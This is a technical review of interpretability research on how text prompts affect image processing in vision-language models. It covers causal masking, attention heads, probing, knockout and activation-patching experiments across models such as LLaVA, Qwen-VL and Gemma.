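# How text prompts change visual processing in vision-language models: the mechanistic evidence

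## How text and images meet inside a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read scanned forms, interpret charts and operate software from screenshots. Most VLMs combine a vision encoder and a language model that developers first trained separately. The vision encoder turns an image into vectors (lists of numbers). The language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word.

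The wording of a prompt can change what a vision-language model does with an image. A model asked about the left half of a photograph may draw more on that half, and one told something false about the photograph may repeat the falsehood. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, try to find where the text takes effect. They need access to a model's activations, the vectors it computes between input and output, so they mostly study models whose weights anyone can download. Two design choices determine much of the answer, namely the order in which image and text enter the language model and the rule for which tokens can use information from which others.

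### One photograph, one question

A user might give a vision-language model a photograph of a table with a red cup on the left and a blue cup on the right, and ask, "What colour is the left cup?"

The photograph goes first to the vision encoder, which cuts it into small square patches and computes a vector for each. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual VLM as an encoder, a lightweight adapter and a language decoder, and notes that every patch exchanges information with every other inside the encoder. The vector for a patch on the left cup can therefore contain information about the right cup. Standard encoders receive no text, so their output for the photograph is the same for any question, though a few experimental encoders also take text as input.

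How finely the vectors divide the picture depends on the model. *PaliGemma* (Beyer, Steiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that uses 256 vectors for an image of 224 by 224 pixels and 4,096 for one of 896 by 896. Gemma 3, a later family of open models from Google, takes images at the larger size but condenses the result to 256 vectors (Gemma Team, *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). According to a code listing in Google's developer guide (Ji, *Gemma explained*, 2025), patches 14 pixels wide form a grid of 64 by 64, and averaging over blocks of four by four reduces it to 16 by 16, so each vector stands for a square 56 pixels across.

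A projection layer then converts each vector to the length the language model expects. PaliGemma uses a single linear layer, and LLaVA, a widely copied open design, uses a small multilayer network. The converted vectors are the image tokens. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes the language model's input as one sequence, with the image tokens followed by the word vectors. In a chat product, a system prompt (a block of standing instructions) usually comes before both.

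The whole sequence passes through the language model's layers (36 in Qwen3-VL-8B, 62 in Gemma 3 27B). Each layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token. Comparing one token's query with another token's key gives a score. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to one, and the token receives the weighted sum of the values. Several attention heads do this in parallel, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token separately.

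Image tokens also pass through the language model's layers, so "the image token" for a patch is a series of vectors, one per layer, and the later ones can differ a good deal from the encoder's output. In *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by training LLaVA-style models whose image tokens skipped the attention step in every layer, while text tokens could still attend to them. With Qwen2.5-3B as the language model, the average score on two vision-centred benchmarks fell from 39.3 to 24.9. With Qwen2.5-7B, it fell less, from 45.0 to 40.8. The language model thus continues the visual processing that the encoder started, and a question could affect that processing if it could reach the image tokens there.

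The answer comes from the last position in the sequence, called the answer position. The model multiplies the final vector at that position by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, which gives each possible next token a score. The correct answer, "red", should score highest.

### Selective reading, recoding and override

The question can affect that answer in more than one way. In selective reading, the image tokens' vectors stay the same, and the question changes which of them later tokens draw on. The question tokens and the answer position give more weight to the image tokens of the red cup when the question contains "left", and to those of the blue cup when it contains "right".

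Recoding changes the image tokens themselves. If the question comes before the photograph, the red cup's tokens might gain a component that marks this cup as the object in question, or might represent its colour more strongly and its shape more weakly. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) uses the word in this sense and contrasts it with a common view in earlier research, that image tokens are "static repositories" from which language tokens retrieve information.

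Override refers only to the model's answer, which follows the text even though the image contradicts it. For example, the left cup in an image is not blue, but the prompt says "The left cup is blue. What colour is the left cup?" and the model answers "blue".

These categories can overlap. A question placed before the image can both recode the image tokens and guide what the answer position takes from them. The cause of an override is also hard to infer from the output alone. The answer position may have taken "blue" directly from the sentence and ignored the photograph, it may have drawn on the wrong cup, or the false sentence may have altered the red cup's tokens before anything used them. All three produce the same word, but a fix for one may not work for another.

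### What the causal mask rules out

Language models generate text from left to right, so a rule called the causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and on earlier tokens in the input. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Understanding*, write this rule as a table M that the model adds to the attention scores before the softmax. The entry for token i drawing on token j is 0 if j is no later than i, and minus infinity if j is later. The softmax turns a score of minus infinity into a weight of exactly zero.

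For a prompt with the image first, this has a strict consequence. Number the tokens from 1, and let the system prompt and the image fill positions 1 to n, so that the question starts at n + 1. Write h(i, ℓ) for the vector of token i after layer ℓ, and h(i, 0) for the vector that enters the language model. Attention under the causal mask, and the feed-forward step after it, give

h(i, ℓ + 1) = F(h(1, ℓ), h(2, ℓ), …, h(i, ℓ)),

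where F stands for the fixed computation of that layer. Nothing from a position later than i appears on the right-hand side.

When a model is asked two different questions about the same photograph, the vectors at positions 1 to n are the same in both runs before the first layer, because they come from the system prompt and the encoder, and neither involves the question. If they are still the same after layer ℓ, they are also the same after layer ℓ + 1, because for every i up to n, h(i, ℓ + 1) is the same function of the same inputs. By induction, the vectors at these positions, including those of the image tokens, are the same after every layer, whatever the user asks.

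A three-token example shows the mechanism. L is the image token for the left cup, R is the image token for the right cup, and Q is a single token that stands for the question. Each row of the attention mask represents a token that receives information, and each column represents a token it can receive information from.

| Image first | L | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| **R** | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
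| **Q** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

L can draw only on itself, so all its weight goes there. Suppose R's scores for L and itself are equal, so each gets half of R's weight. Neither row includes Q, so neither changes with the question, but Q's own row does. Suppose the question contains "left" and Q's scores for L, R and itself are 2, 0 and 0. Softmax then gives L about 79% of the weight. If the question contains "right" instead and the scores are 0, 2 and 0, R gets the 79%. This is purely selective reading, because the answer changes from red to blue while L and R stay the same.

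With the question first, the mask keeps its triangular shape but the tokens change places.

| Question first | Q | L | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Q** | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| **L** | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| **R** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

L now draws on Q in the first layer. Replacing "left" with "right" can therefore change L, which makes recoding possible. However, as the top row shows, Q can no longer access the image, so only tokens after the image can combine the two. Wang and colleagues make the same point when they argue that reversing the order does not solve the problem. In several open models, putting the question first lowers accuracy for reasons related to how the answer position accesses the question.

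The induction proves a property of the architecture, so no experiment on a model with that architecture can overturn it. The proof assumes that the encoder receives no text, that the question does not change how the software crops or scales the image, and that the two runs match up to rounding error. If these assumptions hold and image tokens still change with a later question, a researcher should look for a bug or a difference earlier in the prompt. The result applies to a model whose training is finished. Training on questions and answers shapes the weights, so the image tokens can reflect what people tend to ask, but not what the current user has just asked.

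Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this property in *Read Together, Answer Apart*. They put up to 16 questions about one image into a single prompt and examined the internals of 14 open models, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4 models of several sizes. Because the image came first, earlier questions could not affect the image tokens, so any help they gave to later questions had to pass through the text tokens. The property also saves computation. A system can compute an image's keys and values once, store them, and reuse them for any number of questions, as Liu and colleagues explain.

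### What text can still reach the image tokens

Image tokens cannot draw on text that comes after them, but they can draw on a system prompt, which normally precedes the image. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) found that image tokens in an image-first prompt differed slightly from those of the image alone, a difference they attribute to the system prompt. An instruction such as "You inspect kitchenware for chips and cracks" could in principle change how the model encodes both cups, but the change would be the same for every question that follows.

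The photograph's tokens can also draw on text from earlier turns of a conversation. If a user discusses left cups for three messages and then uploads the photograph, its tokens can draw on all three. Messages sent after the upload cannot alter those tokens.

A second copy of the image avoids the constraint because it comes after the question. Abhinandan and colleagues tried prompts in the order image, question, image, question. The tokens of the second copy can draw on the first question and on every patch of the first copy. The tokens of the first copy do not change.

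Where the software inserts the image therefore matters. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) compares placing the image inside the user's message, where chat templates put it, with placing it at the front of the sequence. At the front, no text precedes the image, so under a causal mask even the system prompt cannot affect how the model processes the image tokens.

Even when the mask allows a token to attend to an earlier one, not every layer can reach it. In Gemma 3, five of every six layers are local and reach back only 1,024 tokens, while the sixth covers the whole input. A 256-token image fits easily within that span, but the newer Gemma-4 models can use far more tokens per image. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examines them with about 1,080 tokens per image, which puts the text before the image beyond the question's reach in the local layers. The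 image then receives 51% to 60% of the question's attention in those layers. When the image is cut to 261 tokens, the earlier text is within reach again and the image's share falls to between 14% and 19%. Raw attention figures therefore need careful interpretation, because a large share on the image can mean only that little else was within reach.

### Other masks and other designs

A causal mask treats image patches as a sequence, like the words in a sentence, although a photograph has no natural first or last patch. In the example, L could not draw on R inside the language model. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) compares causal and bidirectional masks in segmentation, the task of outlining objects, and finds that the causal mask harms the earliest patches most because they have so little context. Several developers have therefore changed the masking rule for images.

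According to Ji's guide, Gemma 3 uses bidirectional attention only with image inputs, so image tokens can attend to each other but not to later text. In the image-first table above, the entry for L attending to R becomes 0, while the entries for L and R attending to Q stay at minus infinity. The induction still holds if we treat the image as a single block. After each layer, the block depends only on itself and what precedes it, so a later question cannot affect it. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026) also states that Gemma 3's image tokens cannot attend to a question that follows the image.

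PaliGemma goes further and removes the causal mask from the image and prompt, keeping it only for the answer. Beyer and colleagues say that this lets image tokens "lookahead" at the task and update their representation. An image token already depends on the question after one layer, so the induction fails at its first step. The model can therefore recode the image based on the prompt even when the image comes first. Gu and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in T5Gemma 2, where a separate encoder processes the image and prompt together, with attention in both directions, before a decoder writes the answer.

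Other researchers have changed the causal mask in existing designs so that image tokens can attend to later text. Wang and colleagues let image tokens attend to the question during fine-tuning and report an average gain of 6.2% over 12 benchmarks, with three different language models. Pei, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference*, changed the mask of LLaVA-7B at inference, although the model had been trained with a causal mask. When image tokens could attend to later text, accuracy rose from 32.0 to 38.5 on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, but only from 22.5 to 23.0 on the similar OCR-VQA.

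Of the two experiments, the one on LLaVA-7B gives stronger evidence about where text acts. The weights stayed fixed and only the image tokens' rows of the attention mask changed, so the whole difference in accuracy must have come through changes in the image tokens. The experiment doesn't show whether the question's content made the difference or whether it helped merely to give the image tokens more positions to attend to.

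Other models keep the image out of the text sequence. In Flamingo, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) inserted cross-attention layers between the layers of a frozen language model. In these layers, the queries come from the text, and the keys and values come from the image features, 64 vectors per image. The prompt can't change those vectors, whether it comes before or after the image, because nothing in the path that computes them receives text. Order still affects which image the text can use. Each text token attends directly only to the image that came just before it, so tokens before the first image have no image to attend to.

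Meta built its Llama 3 vision models on the same principle. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a cross-attention layer after every fourth self-attention layer. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) confirms this arrangement for Llama-3.2 11B, whereas LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 14B take image tokens into the prompt.

| Design | Examples | What an image token can draw on in the language model | Can a later question change it? | Can an earlier question change it? |
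|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal throughout | LLaVA-1.6-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Earlier patches and earlier text | No | Yes |
| Bidirectional within the image | Gemma 3 | The whole image and earlier text | No | Yes |
| Unmasked over image and prompt | PaliGemma, T5Gemma 2 (encoder) | The whole image and the whole prompt | Yes | Yes (PaliGemma always puts the image first) |
| Cross-attention | Flamingo, Llama-3.2 11B | No text; the image features stay outside the text sequence | No | No |

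One result from Gu and colleagues suggests that a model need not lose a great deal when its image tokens are processed without access to the question. They trained a small gate that deletes image tokens after the fifth layer to save computation. In T5Gemma 2, the gate scores tokens that the question may already have shaped, whereas in Gemma 3 4B it scores tokens that depend only on the image. With 80% of the image tokens removed, the Gemma 3 version scored 68.8 on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, against 62.2 for FastV, a rule that keeps the tokens receiving the most attention. Fine-tuning on charts had evidently trained the gate to pick out the patches that chart questions tend to need. However, the T5Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models differ in size and architecture, so comparing their scores does not show how much access to the question helps.

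### How researchers look inside, and what they can conclude

The masks limit what a model can do. To find out what it does within those limits, researchers mainly use a few methods, each of which supports a narrower conclusion than its results may suggest.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. To test whether the left cup's image tokens carry colour, researchers would collect those tokens from many photographs, train the probe to tell red from blue, and try it on new photographs. High accuracy shows that a weighted sum of the activations can extract colour, though the probe may have learned some other cue that accompanies colour. Low accuracy does not prove that the information is missing, because it may be encoded in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect. Control runs help identify false positives. Song and colleagues trained probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B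 and InternVL3-8B to tell whether an object was the one a prompt asked about. They repeated the training with an empty prompt, a plain description of the objects, and a description of objects absent from the image. A probe that succeeded in these controls would have been responding to something other than the task.

The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the model's own output matrix to an intermediate vector as if it were the final one, and lists the words that score highest. Kim and colleagues used it on a LLaVA model built on Qwen2.5-3B and found that image tokens at the last layer often gave words that fit their patch, such as "tail" and "belly" on a cat, although nobody had trained image tokens to name anything. A fitting word shows that the vector points in a direction the output matrix associates with that word, but a nonsense word shows very little. Krojer and colleagues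 tested the logit lens across 15 VLMs and all the layers they studied, using GPT-5 to judge whether the words fit the patch. It gave a fitting description for 24% of image tokens, compared with 68% for their own method, which compares image tokens with the vectors of words in full sentences.

Neither method shows whether the model uses the information the researcher has found. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, tried to measure the gap between what a model encodes and what it uses. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in some 6,000 photographs. For each wrong answer, they checked whether a probe could find both the object and its correct attribute in the image tokens. The probe uses logit-lens rankings to check, layer by layer, whether "red", for example, ranks above the other colour words on the object's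 patches. It found both the object and the correct attribute in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

Since a probe can be wrong, they also derived a lower bound. Let μ be the true share of errors in which the evidence was present. The probe comes up empty whenever the evidence is absent and the probe correctly finds nothing, and sometimes also when the evidence is present and the probe misses it. So

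share of errors where the probe finds nothing ≥ (1 − μ) × (how often it finds nothing when the evidence is absent).

Dividing by the last factor gives an upper bound on 1 − μ, and hence a lower bound on μ. Because nobody can observe that factor directly, Veikherman and colleagues substitute the rate at which the probe finds nothing after they make the evidence less visible, for instance by blurring the object. They assume that this rate is no higher than the factor it replaces. The resulting lower bound on μ is 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

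The bound accounts for the probe's mistakes but not for a difference in the task, because the probe was given a box around the right object and the model had to find the object itself. "Encoded but unused" therefore includes cases in which the model used information from the wrong cup. A further test suggests that the model could at least have used the evidence. When the researchers increased attention to the object's region, they corrected errors twice as often where the probe had found evidence as where it had not. Liu and colleagues report a similar gap in LLaVA-OneVision 7B, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Llama-3-LLaVA-NeXT 8B. For 33.3% of the questions about artistic style in BLINK, a test of visual perception, the right information was present inside the language model but the answer did not reflect it.

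To learn what information a model uses, researchers have to interfere with it. Attention knockout sets chosen entries of the attention mask to minus infinity, so that the answer position, for example, can no longer draw on the image. If accuracy falls, the model was relying on that link. But softmax shifts the blocked attention to other tokens, which could itself lower accuracy, so Abhinandan and colleagues also cut links to random stretches of text of the same length. Even when a direct link is cut, visual information can still reach the answer position through other tokens. When the same researchers blocked the answer position of Qwen3-VL-8B from the image in an image-first prompt, accuracy on 250 yes/no items did not change. The question tokens had already drawn on the image, and the answer position could take the visual information from them. Guo and colleagues made a narrower cut, which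 blocked earlier questions from the image but left their words in place, so missing text could not explain a loss of accuracy.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. One could run the model on the original photograph and on a version with a blue left cup, copy the left cup's image tokens from the second run into the first at some layer, and see whether the answer changes from "red" to "blue". If it does, those tokens carry enough information at that layer to decide the answer. The copied vectors may hold more than colour, though, and the model may also be able to reach the same answer in other ways. Because of the causal mask, the image tokens are identical in two image-first runs that differ only in the question, so patching them changes nothing. To detect an effect of the question, researchers must patch the tokens that come after the image.

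A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Song and colleagues built theirs by taking an object's vectors when the prompt asked about it, subtracting its vectors when the prompt did not, and averaging the differences over many images. Adding such a vector to the blue cup's tokens and subtracting it from the red cup's might make the model answer as though the question had been about the blue cup. This would show that the direction can change the answer, but not that the model normally uses it to do so, because researchers choose the strength and layers that work best, and the change may be larger than any that occurs in normal use. Almost any large change to activations disturbs a network somehow, so Song and colleagues compared their vectors with random ones of the same length, which changed the answers less reliably.

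## How the question selects what is read from the image

With the image first and a causal mask, a question works by selective reading alone. In each attention head, the keys k(j) and values v(j) of the image tokens are the same for every question, while the query q(t) of a text token t depends on the words up to that point. The head computes

α(t, j) = softmax(q(t) · k(j) / √d) and output(t) = Σ α(t, j) v(j),

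where d is the length of the query, and both the softmax and the sum run over all tokens j that t can attend to.

To answer a question about an image, a model has to read the right property as well as look in the right place. "What colour is the left cup?" and "What is the left cup made of?" refer to the same image tokens but need different information from them. A single head's attention weights cannot separate the two properties, because each weight scales a whole value vector. The difference has to come from which heads respond, since each head transforms the values it collects with its own learned weights, or from later processing. An attention map therefore shows which image tokens a head reads from but gives little indication of which properties it reads.

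Attention to the image shifts with the wording of the question. In *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models*, Bi, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave counting questions to nine LLaVA variants of 3.8 to 13 billion parameters and measured attention from the answer digit to the image. Some questions named the object ("How many people are in the picture?"), while others asked more generally about "objects" or "beings". Naming the object activated heads that were inactive under the general wording, whereas "beings" had little effect. Drawing a box around the relevant region barely changed which heads responded. These results are averages over 5,700 samples, so they do not show how attention moves across any one photograph.

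*Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three prompting styles on 1,450 items from TextVQA. It measured attention from the last token of the question, dividing the average per token inside the relevant region by the average over the whole image. The ratio was lowest when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, higher when it asked for a direct answer, and highest when it told the model to concentrate on the relevant region. Across seven models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, the ratio was also higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. This correlation does not establish that the attention caused the correct answers, because large, clear lettering could both attract attention and be easy to read.

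### Localization heads

The average of all heads' attention maps is sparse and noisy, but individual heads can be much more precise. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* that a few heads in each model consistently attend to the object that a phrase describes. They call these localization heads. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the best is head 24 in layer 14.

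Kang and colleagues search for these heads with two criteria, both based on attention from the last input text token. The attention sum is the total weight that a head gives to the image tokens. Most heads give these tokens little weight, so the researchers keep only those whose attention sum, averaged over 1,000 images, exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold where the curve of sorted values bends most sharply (0.24 for LLaVA-1.5-7B).

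The other criterion, spatial entropy, measures whether the attention forms a compact patch. The researchers mark every image token with above-average attention and group neighbouring marked tokens into connected components. If component i contains a share P(i) of the marked tokens, the spatial entropy is

H = −Σ P(i) log P(i).

A single patch gives H = 0, two equal patches give about 0.69, and ten equal patches give about 2.30. For each image, the researchers list the ten heads with the lowest entropy, then rank heads by how often they appear on these lists.

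Neither criterion uses the object's correct location, so a head that always attended to the same corner would pass both. The ranking still predicted how well a head's map overlapped the described object, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model. The sum of the smoothed maps from three heads was enough to draw a box around the object. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, this method found the right object in 86.5% of cases in the validation set of RefCOCO, a collection of photographs with phrases that each describe one object. Shikra-7B, a model fine-tuned to write box coordinates, scored 87.0%.

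An observer can thus read the object's location from a few attention maps. The study did not switch off the heads that produce those maps, so it does not show whether the model itself depends on them.

### High attention with little effect

Attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little information, show why that test matters. Language models often have one at the start of the text. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found sinks among image tokens as well, mostly in the background. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same background patches received high attention whether the text token was "knife" or "cup".

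These tokens have extreme values in a few fixed positions of their vectors. For a token with vector x, the researchers compute

φ(x) = max |x[d]| / (root mean square of x),

where d runs over those positions, and they count the token as a sink if φ(x) is at least 20. In LLaVA-1.5-7B the positions are 1415 and 2533, the same ones that mark sinks in the language model underneath.

Blocking text tokens from attending to the image sinks hardly changed the model's performance, while blocking them from attending to the same number of random image tokens lowered it considerably. A sink can have little effect despite its high attention weight because a token's contribution to a head's output is that weight times the token's transformed value vector. With invented numbers, a sink with weight 0.5 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.05, half as much as a token with weight 0.1 and a vector of length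 1. Kang and colleagues measured these products and found that the sinks contributed much less than other image tokens.

They then moved 60% of the sinks' attention to the remaining image tokens, but only in heads that already concentrated on image content. LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 3.3 to 9.3 on MMVP, a test built from image pairs that a common vision encoder confuses. Most gains on other tests were around one to three points. Applying the same change to every head left the model unable to produce usable answers. The amount of attention on the image therefore affects the output, but the effect depends heavily on which heads are changed.

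Some uninformative image tokens are harmful. Liu and colleagues looked for image keys in LLaVA-OneVision 7B that stayed nearly constant across 1,000 photographs. When they blocked text from attending to such keys in the last ten layers, accuracy on POPE, which tests whether models report objects that aren't in the image, rose from 78.1 to 81.2. Blocking similar keys in early layers made the model much worse, so such keys can evidently help in one part of the network and interfere in another.

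### Visual retrieval heads

To find heads that models depend on, one has to remove them. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, did this in eleven VLMs. They asked each model for the coordinates of a described object, which makes the relevant image tokens easy to define as those that overlap the correct box. For a sample s, the score of a head is

Θ(s) = (1 / |Q|) Σ over t in Q, Σ over j in K, of α(t, j),

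where K is the set of image tokens in the correct box and Q is a chosen set of text tokens. If Q has two tokens, and a head gives 30% and 50% of their attention to the box, its score is 0.40. Averaging over 200 samples gives the final score. The researchers call the highest-scoring heads visual retrieval heads.

The choice of Q mattered most. Q can contain the prompt tokens, which describe the object, or the output tokens, which state its coordinates. The table gives accuracy on RefCOCO after the researchers zeroed the output of 20 heads. An answer counts as correct if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the area they cover together.

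| Model | 20 heads as share of all | No heads masked | 20 random heads | Top 20, scored from prompt tokens | Top 20, scored from output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.6% | 86.1 | 86.0 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.7% | 91.3 | 91.1 | 51.1 | 20.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 2.6% | 93.6 | 92.5 | 15.8 | 8.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.7% | 90.5 | 88.9 | 45.7 | 32.0 |

Park and colleagues conclude that the clearest sign of a head's causal role appears while the model is producing the answer. A plausible reason is that the causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones. In "the woman on the left in blue", the token for "woman" comes before the words that identify which woman, so its attention cannot yet single her out. Averaging attention over such tokens weakens the signal, whereas every output token can use the complete description.

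Scoring heads from output tokens does not always work better, however. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the two methods are practically equal when 20 heads are masked, and when only five are masked, the heads found from prompt tokens do more damage (accuracy falls to 56.1 instead of 79.3). The heads found from prompt tokens also do more damage in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B when 50 are masked. The other scoring choices can also make a large difference. If the score for InternVL3.5-8B counts only how often a head's most-attended token lies in the box, masking the top 20 heads leaves accuracy at 64.0, twice as high as with the summed score.

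Still, the contrast with random heads is large in all eleven models. The biggest drop averaged over three related test sets is about 80 points, and on RefCOCO alone InternVL3-8B loses almost 85. In the seven models outside the table, accuracy falls from 68.8–93.0% to 5.0–21.4%. With random heads, accuracy usually falls by a point or two, although LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B loses eight. One of the seven, PaliGemma2-10B, belongs to a family in which the prompt can alter the image tokens, so its result does not isolate selective reading.

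The score also drops abruptly as more heads are masked. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 79.3 with its top five heads masked but 9.7 with its top ten masked. This suggests that the heads can compensate for one another, so masking them one at a time would understate their importance. The models still write well-formed coordinates, but for the wrong place. Masking heads identified in earlier studies, including localization heads and heads involved in reading written words, did less damage.

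The heads were chosen on a task that requires box coordinates, so they might have served only to write coordinates. The researchers tested this by masking the same heads on seven other sets of questions, about attributes, spatial relations, counting and visual mathematics. Accuracy fell in all 28 combinations of model and test set, by 9 to 41 points. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it fell from 78.2 to 36.9 on questions about single objects and from 88.4 to 74.5 on counting. Masking random heads changed the scores by less than five points in either direction.

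These heads also occupy mostly the same positions in models built on the same language model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B both use Qwen2.5-7B but have different vision encoders and training. According to the published lists, 15 of their top 20 heads on RefCOCO are in the same positions, all in the middle layers. For Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, which both use Qwen3-8B, 18 of the top 20 match. When Park and colleagues masked the heads in LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B at the positions found in Magma-8B, another model based on Llama 3, accuracy fell from 85.8 to 5.8, nearly as far as when they masked the heads found in LLaVA-NeXT itself. They infer that visual retrieval relies on mechanisms in the language model that different vision encoders can share.

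These experiments show that the heads are necessary, but not exactly what they do. Setting a head's output to zero removes it at every position, including the image tokens. Some of the loss in performance could therefore come from changes to the image tokens rather than from a failure to read them. A narrower test would block only the links from text tokens to the target region in those heads, and compare the effect with that of blocking the same number of links to other parts of the image.

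### Causal tokens outside the target

Such a test would be useful because another kind of intervention appears to give the opposite result. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, traced which image positions influence the output. They began with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. They recorded the score s for a clean image and for a noisy version, then copied the vector of one token at one layer from the clean run into the noisy one. The token's causal contribution is

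Γ = (s_patched − s_noisy) / (s_clean − s_noisy).

If the score is 0.30 for the clean image, 0.20 for the noisy one and 0.27 after patching, Γ is 0.7, because patching that one vector restores 70% of the lost score.

A token's influence, Γ, was only weakly correlated with its overlap with the described object's box (0.062 over 100 samples), which suggests that influence did not come mainly from the object. The correlation stayed between −0.02 and 0.09 when the researchers extended the method to DeepSeek-VL, Qwen-2.5, LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-1.5, InternVL and SmolVLM, with two ways of corrupting the image. In CLIP, several of the most influential tokens did not overlap the object.

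Part of the weak correlation may come from how Kumar S and colleagues measure overlap. They divide the area shared by the patch and the box by the total area the two cover, so a patch entirely inside a box 20 times its size scores only 0.05. One of their examples of a mismatch, a token with Γ = 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049, could therefore be a patch in the middle of the object. Pooling images with boxes of different sizes weakens the correlation further. Neither effect explains the influential tokens with zero overlap.

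The stage of processing better explains those findings. Kumar S and colleagues patched the vision encoder, where a token can take in information about an object several image patches away. Retrieval heads operate later, inside the language model, on the encoder's output. The encoder could spread information widely while the language model still depends on heads that attend to the object's position.

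The two studies also measured different outputs. Matching an image to "the lady with the blue shirt" can benefit from the whole scene, whereas box coordinates depend on where the lady is. To compare the results directly, researchers would need to patch the image tokens inside the language model while it answers the same location questions. For now, the tracing results are a reason not to treat a token's grid position as proof of what it contains, but they do not contradict the head-masking results.

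### The route through the text

The knockout experiment by Abhinandan and colleagues showed that the answer position in Qwen3-VL-8B can get some image information through other tokens. In the example of the two cups, the token for "cup" could pick up the colour of the left cup and pass it on to the answer position.

Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) used video to locate the route more precisely in *From Vision to Language*. They gave Qwen2.5-VL 7B and LLaVA-OneVision 7B short videos, each with two Italian descriptions, one correct and one altered in a single detail. The prompt contained the instruction "Choose the correct description" and the two options. They then blocked different parts of the text from attending to the video in every layer and checked which description the model gave the higher probability.

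Blocking the response tokens from attending to the video changed accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. Blocking the instruction changed it by less than one point on questions about space and cause. Blocking the instruction and both options lowered accuracy by 10.6 to 15.5 points, even though the response could still attend to the video. On spatial questions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL 7B fell from 67% to about 55%, close to the 54% it scored without the video. Almost all the video information that influenced these answers had passed through the text of the options.

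The instruction mattered little here because it was the same for every video and named nothing in it. An ordinary question such as "What colour is the left cup?" does name something, so its tokens may well function as the options do in this experiment. Within the options, nouns were among the words whose access to the video mattered most. Verbs became more important when the options differed in the order of events, but those results are hard to interpret because both models scored below chance on such items even with the full video. They did so partly because they preferred certain time words regardless of what the video showed.

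These results seem at odds with the finding that attention from output tokens is the best guide to retrieval heads. If the response hardly needs direct access to the video, its attention to the visual input should not matter much. The masking procedure may partly explain the conflict, because Park and colleagues used output tokens to find the heads but then switched them off for all tokens, including those in the question. The tasks may also differ in when the model needs the image. Choosing between two descriptions requires a judgement that an option's tokens can carry forward, whereas writing four coordinates may require the model to attend to the image again for each number. Blocking only the output tokens from attending to the image during the coordinate task would test this.

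### Information that does not reach the answer

A model can attend to the right part of an image and still answer wrongly. Several attention studies report this, which supports the finding in *Encoded but Unused* of a gap between what a model encodes and what it uses. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B was asked to count details in images altered to contradict what people usually see. In later layers, its attention settled on the relevant parts, such as an animal's legs, but it still miscounted. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) used a measure of relative attention, intended to discount tokens that attract attention without being relevant to the question. On TextVQA, attention favoured the correct region in most layers even when the answer was wrong.

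Attribution methods identify the pixels an answer depends on, without using attention maps. An early version, in *Towards Perceiving Small Visual Details in Zero-shot Visual Question Answering* (2023), computes the gradient of the model's answer with respect to each pixel and crops the image to the region where the gradient is largest. If the model answers more accurately from the crop, it had located the detail in the full image but could not recognize it at that size.

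Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, search instead for a small set of pixels whose blurring makes the answer's image-dependent words improbable, and whose restoration to an otherwise blurred image makes those words probable again. They applied this method to LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-OneVision and Cambrian, and judged by eye whether the highlighted region made sense in 100 samples. On spatial and reasoning questions, models often answered wrongly even when the region made sense. Cambrian did well on counting but often relied on regions that a person would not have chosen. Because the study compares models on the same questions and does not vary the question on a fixed image, its maps show which regions an answer depended on, but not how those regions would change with a different question.

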